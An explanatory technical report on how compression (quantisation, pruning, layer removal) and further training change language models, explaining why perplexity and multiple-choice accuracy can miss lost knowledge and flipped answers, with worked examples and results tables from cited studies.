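# Evaluating language model robustness under compression and continued training

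## Compression, further training and the standard tests

A large language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, store what it has learned. People routinely change these weights after the developer has finished and tested the model. Some compress the model so that it fits on cheaper hardware or answers faster. Others train it further to add a skill or a style of answering. Either way, the published scores describe a different model, and whoever made the change usually checks the new one with a short list of standard tests.

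### Rounding the weights

Developers mostly release weights as 16-bit numbers. A model with 70 billion weights takes 140 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight and 35 at 4 bits. For the largest models, this difference determines whether they can run at all. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) reports that a model with 175 billion weights takes 326 gigabytes (counting in multiples of 1,024), more than any single graphics processor could hold at the time. The 3-bit version took about 63 gigabytes and ran on a single processor.

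Quantisation means storing numbers with fewer bits. Its plainest form rounds each weight to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid, which is also the most common form according to the survey *Low-bit Model Quantization for Deep Neural Networks* (2025). With b bits there are 2^b grid points and one step fewer than that. Gholami, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Quantization Methods for Efficient Neural Network Inference*, accordingly define the step size, or scale, as the range divided by the number of steps:

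scale = (max − min) / (2^b − 1)

Take five weights between −0.60 and 0.90. The range is 1.50, 4 bits give 15 steps, and the scale comes to 0.10.

| Original weight | Stored code (0 to 15) | Recovered weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.60 | 0 | −0.60 | 0 |
| −0.23 | 4 | −0.20 | +0.03 |
| 0.04 | 6 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| 0.31 | 9 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| 0.90 | 15 | 0.90 | 0 |

The file stores the codes, the scale and the starting point of the grid, and the computer uses them to calculate approximate weights. Inside the range, no error exceeds half a step, but the most extreme weight sets the step for all the others. If 0.90 is replaced with 2.40, the scale doubles to 0.20 and the weight 0.31 is rounded to 0.40, an error of 0.09 instead of 0.01. One remedy is to shorten the range and accept a large error on the extreme value. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) describes this as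 a trade-off between clipping error and rounding error. Another remedy is to give each small group of weights its own scale. For groups of 128, Frantar and colleagues report that this takes about 0.15 extra bits per weight.

A model computes with both its weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers produced as a text passes through its layers. Practitioners write W4A16 for 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W8A8 for 8 bits of each. Weights are fixed, so they can be rounded once, without time pressure. Activations are computed afresh for every text and contain worse outliers. In models above roughly 6 billion weights, a few dimensions carry values about 100 times the typical size. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) bases its method on this finding. When activations are rounded, such a value distorts its neighbours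 as 2.40 did above, but much more severely. Rounding only the weights avoids this problem and still speeds up generation, because most of the delay comes from loading weights from memory.

Three names come up constantly in the files that people download:

- GPTQ rounds a layer's weights a column at a time and after each rounding adjusts the columns still to come, so that the layer's output stays close to the original.
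- AWQ enlarges the weights that meet large activations before rounding them, and shrinks the corresponding inputs to match, so that the important weights lose less.
- GGUF builds are files for llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models on ordinary computers, which rounds weights in small groups; they come in a range of bit widths.

Both GPTQ and AWQ measure typical activations by running calibration data, a small sample of text, through the model during compression. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, showed how much this information can help by rounding a model of 6.7 billion weights to 3 bits and measuring perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token on a text; lower is better). Plain rounding raised perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping 1% of the weight channels at 16 bits lowered it to 11.39 when they chose the channels by the size of the activations, but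 only to 22.37 when they chose by the size of the weights.

### Removing weights and layers

Pruning deletes parts of the model instead of storing them at lower precision. The oldest method, magnitude pruning, sets the smallest weights to zero regardless of the inputs they multiply. Suppose a neuron multiplies an input of 50 by a weight of 0.1 and an input of 1 by a weight of 0.5. Magnitude pruning removes the first weight, which contributes 5 to the output, and keeps the second, which contributes 0.5.

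Wanda, the method of Sun and colleagues, corrects for this by scoring each weight as its size times the norm of its input over the calibration data:

score = |weight| × ‖input‖

Wanda scores a model's weights, then removes the lowest-scoring ones separately for each output neuron. With half its weights removed, LLaMA-7B averaged 54.2% on seven tests under Wanda and 46.9% under magnitude pruning, compared with 60.0% for the intact model. The 70-billion-weight LLaMA-2 fell only from 67.1% to 67.0% under Wanda. Scattered zeros barely speed up a model, however, because hardware handles them badly. A regular pattern, such as two zeros in every four consecutive weights, does run faster but lowers accuracy more, with LLaMA-7B falling to 48.5%.

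Another way to compress a language model is to remove whole layers. The model is a stack of similar layers, each of which adds its output to a running sum, so it still works after a few are removed. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) describes a method that finds the block of layers that rotates the running sum by the smallest angle, deletes it, and if necessary "heals" the damage with a little further training. The paper suggests that shallow layers probably store knowledge, while deeper ones matter for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. If that is right, a quiz on facts is a poor way to test a model that has lost its deeper layers.

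Some projects combine deletion with longer retraining. For example, *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) describes a Polish model made by structured pruning followed by distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a large model's output probabilities.

These compression methods usually calibrate on only 128 passages of 2,048 tokens each, and their developers generally assumed that the choice of text made little difference. *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (Williams and Aletras, 2023) tested this assumption on 1,800 compressed models that differed in method, base model and calibration set. The assumption mostly held for quantisation, where average accuracy with one 4-bit method typically moved by about 0.2 points between sources. Pruning was more sensitive. When LLaMA-7B was pruned using each of ten random samples from the same web corpus, its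 accuracy on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, ranged from 52.7% to 61.7%. RTE has few questions, so some of that spread is probably noise.

Averages may also hide opposite effects on different abilities. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) compares 15 calibration sources for heavy pruning and reports that higher-perplexity text was associated with better retention of general abilities but worse retention of maths and code. These effects offset each other in a single average, so the paper calls the apparent robustness "an averaging artifact".

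### Training that comes after pretraining

Pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, adjusts the model's weights to predict the next token in a huge body of general text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer requests. Fine-tuning is any further training of a pretrained model on new data. Instruction tuning, usually the next stage, is fine-tuning on example requests paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning typically follows. In this stage, the model generates its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The ratings can come from a model of human preferences or from a mechanical check, such as whether the final number is right.

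Developers repeat these stages and add new ones. *Efficient Reasoning Models* (Feng, Ma and Wang, 2025) surveys many methods that train a model that already reasons well to reason more briefly. One of them, THINKPRUNE, rewards only correct answers within a token limit, and tightens the limit as training goes on. A company that downloads a model may then fine-tune it again on its own documents.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. An adapter is a small set of new weights that can be trained with less computation and memory while the original weights stay frozen. In LoRA, the most popular kind, the adapter for each weight matrix is a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to the frozen original. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a pair with an inner width of 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million, under 1%. After training, the product can be folded into the original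 weights, and nothing in the model's structure then shows that an adapter was used. QLoRA trains the adapter on top of a quantised model, so the same model undergoes both compression and further training.

A compressed model should behave like its baseline, which is the model before the change. Fine-tuning is meant to change a model's behavior in one respect, and the worry is that it also changes other behavior.

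### The usual report

Papers on compressed models usually report perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and accuracy on a handful of tests, with each result beside the baseline's. Frantar and colleagues used WikiText-2, two other corpora and three short tests. Sun and colleagues used WikiText and seven tests. Williams and Aletras gathered all the accuracy tests from the original papers on four compression methods and found ten, most of them about common sense.

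Four tests appear most often below. MMLU has four-option questions from 57 subjects. ARC has school science questions, divided into an easy set and a challenge set. In HellaSwag, the model reads the beginning of an everyday scene and picks the most plausible ending. GSM8K has arithmetic word problems and is the only one of the four that requires the model to write out a solution.

Lee, Park and colleagues, in *Exploring the Trade-Offs*, ran a much larger study of this kind, on models from 1 billion to 405 billion weights. Here are some of their scores for the instruction-tuned Llama models, in per cent, before and after 4-bit AWQ:

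| Model | Storage (GB) | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 → 0.5 | 42.1 → 38.5 | 59.6 → 53.8 | 45.4 → 40.5 | 33.4 → 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 → 4 | 60.2 → 58.5 | 80.2 → 79.1 | 68.1 → 66.3 | 76.7 → 73.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 140 → 35 | 69.5 → 69.8 | 86.7 → 86.2 | 82.3 → 81.3 | 88.7 → 90.8 |

The tests clearly detect some effects of compression. The smallest model scored lower on every test, and its GSM8K score fell by nearly half. The largest of the three models moved by only a point or two in either direction, and most readers of such a table would conclude that compression had cut it to a quarter of its size without harming it.

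### Scoring an answer that nobody writes

Whether that verdict is safe depends partly on how the percentages come about. On MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag the model normally writes nothing at all. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out the procedure in the Language Model Evaluation Harness, the widely used test software that they maintain. The program appends each answer option to the question and reads off the probability that the model assigns to every token of the option, given all that precedes it. It adds up the logarithms:

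log P(option | question) = Σ log P(token | question and earlier tokens of the option)

The option with the highest total counts as the model's answer. In the usual MMLU format, the options are the letters A to D, so scoring an item only requires comparing four probabilities for one token.

Scores need to be corrected for answer length, because every extra token lowers the summed log-probability. Suppose a question asks what plants take from the air to make sugar, and the model assigns a log-probability of −2.3 to "oxygen", which is one token, and −3.0 to "carbon dioxide", which is two. Oxygen has the higher total, but carbon dioxide has the higher average per token, at −1.5 against −2.3. The harness reports a version of the score that divides by length in bytes, and a model can get the same item right under this version and wrong under the raw total, or the reverse.

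The wording of the prompt matters even more. Biderman and colleagues scored Mixtral-8x7B on ARC-Challenge at 56.7% with a format that presents each answer as a continuation of the question, and at 81.3% with the MMLU format. That gap is much larger than most compression losses, so a comparison with the baseline is meaningful only if both models are tested with an identical set-up. This requires testing the baseline again rather than copying its score from its developer's report.

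Scoring by probability takes little compute, is repeatable, and works on base models that cannot hold a conversation. The habit comes from evaluating those models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that probability scoring is more common for evaluating pretraining, while checking a written answer is standard for later stages. Compression researchers have carried probability scoring over to chat models. It is still current practice, and *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) uses the same harness and log-likelihoods for its multiple-choice tasks.

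But the method depends only on how the model ranks the options. A baseline model might put 70% of its probability on the correct letter, B. After a drastic change, it might put 3% on B, 2% on A, 1% each on C and D, and the remaining 93% on tokens that begin no sensible answer. Both versions would be marked correct, though a user who typed the question into the second would almost always get nonsense. Damage this severe would show up in perplexity, but milder damage might not. Items of this kind also don't test anything that happens after the first few tokens, such as carrying an argument through to its end or keeping to a format.

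Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) observe in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that people assume compression did negligible harm when a model's accuracy is similar before and after. They dispute this inference because they found that many individual answers change even when overall accuracy doesn't. Lee and colleagues tested a 4-bit AWQ version of the 405-billion-weight Llama-3.1, which averaged 82.2% on six older tests, slightly above the baseline's 81.9%. But on IFEval, where the model has to write text that obeys explicit instructions, it dropped from 76.2% to 47.5%. Someone who checked only the six older tests would have missed this. A GPTQ version of the same model, also at 4 bits, lost only 3.3 points on IFEval, so bit width alone cannot explain the drop, and the fault may lie in that particular AWQ build. Since this case may be unusual, the broader question is whether other changed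 models can also pass the standard tests and still be worse in ways that matter to their users.

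## What perplexity detects and what it averages away

Perplexity usually comes first in a report on a compressed model, and developers often tune their compression methods by it. To calculate it, a program runs the model over a fixed text, notes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the logarithms:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

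N is the number of tokens, and the exponent is the mean loss in nats (units of the natural logarithm). A model that gave every token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8.

The average does not show which tokens became harder to predict. Suppose that 2% of the tokens in a text belong to rare words, names and dates, and that compression raises the loss on each of them by 2 nats and leaves the other tokens unchanged. The mean loss rises by 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 nats, which multiplies perplexity by e^0.04, an increase of about 4% (from 8.00 to 8.33, for example). But each rare token has become e^2, or about seven, times less likely. Raising the loss on every token by 0.04 nats would increase perplexity by the same 4%, and probably no user would notice. Gains can also cancel losses, so if the loss on each of the other tokens fell by 0.041 nats, perplexity would not change.

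Whether compression really concentrates its damage like this is an empirical matter, and several papers from 2026 tested it.

### Facts that go missing

Outliers make activations hard to round, so current methods first multiply the activations by a rotation matrix, which spreads each outlier over many values, and undo the rotation after rounding. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, applied this method at 4 bits to the input of every linear layer in four models. They then asked each model 2,000 questions from two trivia collections, TriviaQA and NQ-Open. The test was closed-book, so the models had to answer from their weights, with no passage to read. The results below, with accuracy in per cent, come from settings tuned for the lowest perplexity.

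| Model | Perplexity | TriviaQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.81 → 8.36 (+7%) | 56.2 → 50.3 (−10%) | 21.5 → 18.2 (−15%) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.39 → 10.86 (+16%) | 35.5 → 29.6 (−17%) | 14.4 → 11.3 (−22%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.90 → 8.67 (+10%) | 47.3 → 41.1 (−13%) | 22.4 → 17.3 (−23%) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.73 → 9.27 (+6%) | 53.4 → 45.9 (−14%) | 18.0 → 16.0 (−11%) |

Perplexity rose by 6 to 16%, and closed-book accuracy fell by 10 to 23%. Perplexity and accuracy have no common scale, so it means little that the second range is higher. But the results show that a rise in perplexity that many people would accept can come with the loss of a tenth or more of a model's correct answers.

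A control experiment gives stronger evidence that models with nearly equal perplexity can lose very different amounts of knowledge. On Llama-3.2-3B, with no clipping of large values, Sathyanarayanan and Xu replaced the rounding error with random noise of the same power. Perplexity was 8.84 with rounding and 8.94 with noise, but of the 777 questions that the baseline had answered correctly, the rounded model lost 227 and the noisy model lost 506. The gap was much smaller on Qwen3-1.7B (211 against 247), and models are not deployed with added noise.

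The lost answers were also mostly obscure. The researchers roughly measured how widely known a fact is by counting how many of the other three models could answer the same question. At its best 4-bit setting, each model lost 43 to 51% of the answers that no other model had. Of the answers that all four models had, three models lost only 6 to 9%, and Qwen3-1.7B lost 19%. The pattern persisted among answers that the models had held with similar confidence, so initial uncertainty about obscure facts does not fully explain it. Much as in the invented example, the damage fell on material that makes up little of an ordinary text.

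Perplexity was much better at ranking settings. In 33 of 34 pairs of settings for the same model, the one with the larger rise in perplexity also lost more closed-book accuracy. The researchers had included some deliberately poor settings, which probably made the ranking easier. Even so, a purpose-built retrieval test, in which the model had to recall associations between random tokens, ranked only 27 of the 34 pairs correctly.

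This ordering is less reliable when the errors are of different kinds. Signed 4-bit rounding has levels from −7 to 7, so if the largest activation is 70, the step is 10 and every value between −5 and 5 becomes zero. Without rotation, this happened to 93 to 98% of the values entering one type of layer. Rounding then removes part of the signal instead of adding noise to it. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded the activations at one point in the network to 3 bits, models kept 0.1% of their accuracy at copying a repeated sequence, compared with 68% when the activations received noise of the same size.

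In the full models, the effect was less consistent. An unrotated 6-bit version of Qwen3-1.7B and a rotated 4-bit version had similar perplexities (14.98 and 14.19), but the unrotated version lost 23 points on TriviaQA while the rotated one lost 12. The other three models showed no comparable gap. Perplexity is therefore safer for choosing between settings of one method than between methods that degrade a model in different ways.

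### Words that a model writes but cannot define

Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, looked for the same kind of loss in GGUF builds. They tested 27 models with 0.35 to 14 billion weights at several bit widths, mostly down to Q2_K, a format that uses about 2.6 bits per weight. For each of 429 rare English words, the model had to write sentences that included the word and, in a separate prompt, define it. A program checked the definitions against lists of accepted synonyms. Two language models then regraded all of the roughly 98,000 definitions, without knowing which build had produced them, and found drops of similar size.

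Compression affected the two abilities differently in small models. When compressed to Q2_K, Granite-4.0-H-1B included the requested word almost as often as before, but the share of its definitions that were correct fell from 84% to 48%. The 16-bit model correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song, while the compressed model suggested that the word might be a misspelling of "dire" and used it in a fluent sentence that began "We decided to take a dirge through Europe".

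Including a word that the prompt supplies is much easier than defining it, so this contrast alone would not show that rare words are affected most. The researchers therefore also asked the models to define 100 common words. Six of the eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights lost significantly more of their rare-word definitions than of their common-word definitions. One of them, LFM2-700M, lost 42% of its rare-word definitions but showed no significant change on the common words.

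But most models above about 3 billion weights lost little even at Q2_K, and no model with at least 1 billion weights had a significant loss at the widely used 4-bit level Q4_K_M. Compression also doesn't always damage rare knowledge first. Singh and colleagues cite a study of three models with 8 to 9 billion weights, in which compression reduced accuracy more on questions about popular subjects than on questions about obscure ones.

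They measured perplexity on WikiText-2 for nine series of builds. For seven of the series, the table compares the Q2_K build with the most precise build.

| Model | Rise in perplexity | Fall in correct definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0-H-7B | 18% | none |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 26% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45% | 4% |
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 48% | 44% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (Unsloth build) | 94% | 44% |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 138% | 49% |
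| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 145% | 67% |

Across all nine series, larger rises in perplexity generally went with larger losses of definitions (rank correlation 0.96). But when perplexity had risen by about 45%, Qwen2.5-7B had lost almost none of its definitions, while Granite-4.0-H-1B had lost nearly half. A limit of 30%, for example, would reject Qwen2.5-7B at that point but accept Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had lost a fifth of its definitions.

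An absolute perplexity limit works no better, because a damaged larger model can score about the same as a healthy smaller one. Qwen2.5-3B at 3 bits had a perplexity of 15.38 and defined 47% of the rare words, while the uncompressed Qwen2.5-0.5B had a perplexity of 15.29 and defined 68%. The two models divide text into the same tokens, so their perplexities are directly comparable.

Results for one build may not carry over to another build of the same model. At 2 bits, Ollama's compressed version of Llama-3.2-1B lost 61% of its correct definitions, and Unsloth's lost 44%. Quantisation cannot explain all of this difference, because even at 16 bits the two builds gave identical wording for only 63 of the 429 definitions. A published perplexity table is therefore weak evidence about a file that somebody else made, even if the model name and bit width match.

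### Changes inside the network

People want to preserve a model's internal features as well as its answers. Researchers try to understand models with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activations down into thousands of features. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable pattern in the text, and some researchers use these features to monitor or steer a model. They usually identify the features in the uncompressed version, so using them on a quantised version depends on whether they keep their meaning.

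In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) ran the same tokens through the original model and a copy with rounded weights, and used one unchanged autoencoder to read both. A feature counted as surviving if its activity in the two models correlated above 0.9, and as degraded if the correlation was between 0.5 and 0.9. When Duan rounded the weights of Gemma-2-2B to 7 bits, perplexity improved by 5.6% while 18.7% of the active features degraded. At 6 bits, only 51.3% survived, although perplexity rose by 4%. When Duan measured perplexity again with overlapping windows of text, it fell by 3.5%.

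The perplexity part of this finding is weakly supported. The unrounded model had a perplexity of 458.5 when Duan cut the text into short blocks and 46.4 with overlapping windows. Sathyanarayanan and Xu obtained 8.73 for Gemma-2-2B on the same collection of text, with a beginning-of-text marker at the start of every window. Duan's set-up apparently made the model perform unusually badly, so a small improvement from that starting point is weak evidence of how perplexity behaves when the model is working normally.

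The changes in the features are better established, since comparing the original model with itself gave perfect agreement. It is harder to judge how serious they are. The cut-off of 0.9 is a convention, and the share of features that survive depends on it. In the small Pythia-70M, which Duan also tested, 80% of features survived 6-bit rounding with a cut-off of 0.8, and 44% with a cut-off of 0.95. No feature in Gemma fell below a correlation of 0.5 until the weights were reduced to 5 bits. Duan also did not test whether the degraded features changed what the model wrote. The result is mainly a warning to people who find a feature in the full model and then rely on it in a quantised one, since an unchanged perplexity does not show that the feature still means the same thing.

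### Why some tests follow perplexity and others do not

Multiple-choice scoring depends only on how the options rank, so accuracy can hold steady while perplexity rises. Accuracy can also fall while perplexity barely changes. If the correct option has a log-probability of −4.0 and its closest rival −4.2, a loss of 0.3 nats on the correct option alone makes the answer wrong but hardly changes an average over thousands of tokens.

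How closely the two measures move together varies a great deal from test to test. Xu (2026), in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, examined low-rank compression, which replaces a large weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones. The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had between 270 million and 27 billion weights. These were the correlations between perplexity and accuracy:

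| Test | What the model has to do | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | choose the likeliest ending of a scene | 0.77 |
| PIQA | choose the sensible way to do an everyday task | 0.75 |
| ARC, easy set | answer school science questions | 0.68 |
| ARC, challenge set | answer harder science questions | 0.62 |
| WinoGrande | choose which of two nouns fits a sentence | 0.45 |
| BoolQ | answer yes or no about a passage | 0.20 |

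Xu offers three reasons. In the first five tests, the evaluation program sums log-probabilities over a sequence of tokens, much as a perplexity calculation does, while a BoolQ answer depends on a single token. WinoGrande's creators removed items that could be solved from surface word patterns, so fluency alone no longer helps. In HellaSwag, the right ending is usually also the most natural continuation, while "yes" and "no" are equally fluent answers to a BoolQ question about a passage.

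These explanations are plausible, but six tests cannot separate them, because BoolQ differs from HellaSwag in both scoring and subject matter. Xu also did not study quantisation or pruning. Still, HellaSwag's place at the top is a problem for the usual report on a compressed model, because adding a HellaSwag score to a perplexity score partly measures the same thing twice.

Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Predicts Recovery*, did study quantisation and pruning, on ten financial tasks. Some were classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence about a company is positive. Others were questions that mostly required the model to find figures in a report and calculate with them. The averages for Llama-3.1-8B, calibrated on Wikipedia text wherever a method needed calibration, were as follows:

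| Version | Perplexity | Classification | Numerical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.22 | 65.4 | 62.7 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit weights and activations | 7.33 | 65.6 | 61.9 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit weights | 7.49 | 64.7 | 57.2 |
| AWQ, 4-bit weights | 7.62 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| Plain rounding, 4-bit weights | 7.96 | 61.7 | 57.6 |
| SparseGPT, half the weights removed | 9.57 | 51.8 | 44.4 |
| Wanda, four of every eight weights removed | 18.17 | 46.5 | 21.9 |

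Perplexity ranks all six methods correctly for classification but not for numerical questions. GPTQ had a lower perplexity than AWQ, yet it scored 3.8 points lower on the numerical questions and did no better than plain rounding. More than half of the gap with AWQ came from one test, FinQA, which requires multi-step calculations. GPTQ scored 36.9% on it and AWQ scored 45.8%.

The choice of calibration text may explain part of this. GPTQ fits its rounding to that text, and Ye and colleagues measured perplexity on held-out text from the same Wikipedia collection. This could lower GPTQ's perplexity without improving its arithmetic. When they calibrated GPTQ on a similar amount of text made from financial tasks, its average score on the numerical questions recovered 3.0 of the 5.5 points it had lost. AWQ, which uses calibration text only to set scaling factors, gained nothing from the switch.

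Perplexity ranks the models perfectly on classification only when scores are averaged across the five tasks. On one task, yes-or-no questions about gold market headlines, the Wanda model scored 41.9 and the SparseGPT model 23.7, although Wanda's perplexity was nearly twice as high. Ye and colleagues scored classification from the probabilities of the labels, but the numerical questions required written answers of up to 2,048 tokens. The most damaged pruned model reached that limit on about 45% of the numerical questions, usually while repeating itself or drifting off topic, compared with typically fewer than 4% for baseline models. Pruning had therefore damaged the ability to finish an answer as well as the ability to calculate, and perplexity doesn't measure whether a model can complete its response.

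### What perplexity is good for

Perplexity is still a reasonable first test. It requires only a text and one pass of the model over it, with no answer key or grader. Every token contributes a measurement, so the score is usually less noisy than accuracy on a few hundred questions. In the studies above, perplexity generally ranked versions of the same model in roughly the right order.

Perplexity is most convincing at detecting builds that do not work at all, because their scores can be so far from those of working models that no exact threshold is needed. In the nine series of Singh and colleagues, the models that still worked at Q2_K had perplexities between 11 and 46. Qwen2.5-3B's perplexity rose from 9.04 before compression to 21,797 at Q2_K, and the compressed model produced only strings of digits and fragments of mixed scripts.

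Such files do reach the public. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested 305 builds of code-capable models from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Six builds solved none of the 164 programming tasks, and a seventh solved no more than 6. All seven were heavily quantised versions of models with at most 4 billion weights. They ran without crashing and produced text at normal speed.

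Patodiya rebuilt five of the failed files from the original weights and got exactly the same numbers, so the files were not corrupt and would have passed an integrity check. The problem was rounding these particular models so coarsely without calibration data. With calibration, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B went from solving no tasks to solving 76 to 113 at three of its four failing levels. Based on the Qwen2.5-3B result, a perplexity run would probably have caught most of these failures before anyone published the files. So would Patodiya's screen of 15 programming tasks, which took about 30 seconds of generation per file.

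For builds that do work, what perplexity detects depends largely on which tokens enter the average. In the invented example, perplexity over the whole text rose by 4%, but perplexity over the rare tokens alone would have risen about sevenfold. A hospital could measure perplexity separately on drug names. KL divergence, which compares the changed model's next-token probabilities with the baseline's, also keeps gains on some tokens from cancelling losses on others. Sathyanarayanan and Xu recommend reporting a test of stored knowledge beside perplexity, and Ye and colleagues recommend running both versions of the model on examples of the work it will do.

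## Answers that change while accuracy stays the same

When two versions of a model answer the same questions, every question has one of four outcomes. Suppose that the baseline answers 720 of 1,000 questions correctly and a compressed version answers 715:

| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline right | 660 | 60 | 720 |
| Baseline wrong | 55 | 225 | 280 |
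| Total | 715 | 285 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls from 72.0% to 71.5%, which most people would accept. But the compressed model has lost 60 correct answers and gained 55 others. Researchers call both kinds of change flips, so the flip rate here is 11.5%. It depends on the sum of the two counts, while the change in accuracy depends only on their difference. (A gap as small as 60 losses against 55 gains could easily be due to chance.)

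Two accuracy scores only loosely limit the flip rate. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) show in *The Illusion of Equivalency* that the share of questions both models get right is at most the lower of the two accuracies and at least their sum minus 100%. In the example, that share could be from 43.5% to 71.5%, so the flip rate could be from 0.5% to 56.5%. *Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs* (2026) gives an extreme case in which two models each score 50% on a task with two possible answers and disagree on every item.

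On some of the 225 questions that both models get wrong, the compressed model may pick a different wrong answer. Dutta and colleagues leave these changes out of the flip rate, partly because two written answers rarely match word for word. On multiple-choice tests, counting them would raise the flip rates by about a fifth on HellaSwag and two-fifths on ARC and MMLU.

### How many answers flip

Dutta and colleagues compressed chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families, with 6 to 70 billion weights. Their main comparison covers six quantisation schemes on seven short tests. Accuracy stayed within 2% of the baseline, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped. Only an 8-bit GPTQ version that kept its activations at 16 bits had almost no flips. This version is a useful control because it shows that the test procedure did not cause flips by itself.

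Harder tests generally had more flips. With one 4-bit scheme, 8 to 16% of answers flipped on MMLU and 3 to 6% on PIQA. On GSM8K, where the model has to write out its working, 12 to 30% of answers flipped in the 8-bit and 4-bit versions made by one method. Pruning also flipped answers. As Dutta and colleagues removed more of Llama-2-13B's last layers, flips rose almost linearly, even before MMLU accuracy changed.

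They also tested whether models with more flips write worse answers, using MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations, with GPT-4 grading the replies out of ten. Llama-2-70B scored 7.43 before compression and between 6.80 and 7.23 afterwards, and among the larger models, versions with more flips on MMLU tended to score lower. In one obvious error, the 4-bit version included a book from 1954 when asked for books published after 1980. However, the 8-bit GPTQ version of Llama-2-70B lost 0.21 points with hardly any flips, and one compressed version of the 13-billion-weight model scored 0.35 points higher than its baseline. The researchers attribute such gains to noise in the grading. The same noise must affect the losses, most of which were around 0.4 to 0.6 points, so the link between flips and writing quality is plausible but not firmly established.

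Rababah and colleagues extended the comparison down to 2 bits, with four models of 3 to 8 billion weights in eight GGUF formats. They recorded "correctness agreement", the share of questions that both models answer correctly (66% in the invented example). The highest value was 68.2%, for a 6-bit version of Mistral-7B on ARC, and the paper treats this as a flip rate of 31.8%. That is a mistake, because the other 31.8% includes questions that both models got wrong. The correct formula is:

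flip rate = baseline accuracy + compressed accuracy − 2 × correctness agreement

For Mistral this comes to 80.8 + 71.0 − 136.4, or 15.4%. Here are the figures for Llama-3.2-3B on ARC, in per cent, with flip rates calculated in the same way:

| Version | Accuracy | Both models right | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 74.1 | | |
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 62.8 | 57.3 | 22.3 |
| 4-bit (Q4_K) | 62.0 | 57.3 | 21.5 |
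| 3-bit (Q3_K) | 60.4 | 55.2 | 24.1 |
| 2-bit (Q2_K) | 54.2 | 50.2 | 27.9 |

Most of the flips are already present at 8 bits, and going down to 4 bits adds none. This is suspicious, because rounding weights to 8 bits rarely does much damage. Accuracy also fell by 11 points at 8 bits, while Vicuna-7B's rose by 10. The baselines and the compressed models probably had different test set-ups. If so, these flip rates overstate the effect of compression, and the decline in agreement from 4 bits to 2 is the more reliable finding.

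### Why close decisions change

Compression usually shifts the probability of every option a little. Whether the answer changes depends on how far ahead the first choice was. Two measures describe the size of the shift:

KL divergence = Σ p × log(p / q)

total variation = ½ × Σ |p − q|

Here p is the baseline's probability for a token, q is the changed model's, and the sums run over all tokens. Both measures are zero when the models agree exactly. Total variation is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. KL divergence depends on ratios, so it becomes large when a token that the baseline considered likely becomes very unlikely. In the two invented questions below, the same amount of probability moves from option A to option B:

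| Question | Baseline (A / B / rest) | Compressed (A / B / rest) | Total variation | KL divergence (nats) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.50 / 0.40 / 0.10 | 0.44 / 0.46 / 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.008 | A becomes B |
| Clear | 0.90 / 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.84 / 0.11 / 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.023 | A stays |

Only the close decision flips, even though it has the smaller KL divergence. Felicio (2026) proves in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* that the first choice can change only if total variation is at least half of the baseline's lead. Overturning a lead of 0.10 therefore requires a total variation of at least 0.05, and overturning a lead of 0.85 requires at least 0.425.

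Close decisions also explain why gains and losses nearly balance. Models tend to have smaller leads when they are wrong, so their wrong answers change more often. This roughly offsets the fact that only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer on a four-option question makes it right. On MMLU, Dutta and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B's first choice led by 0.76 on average when it was right and by 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit version changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

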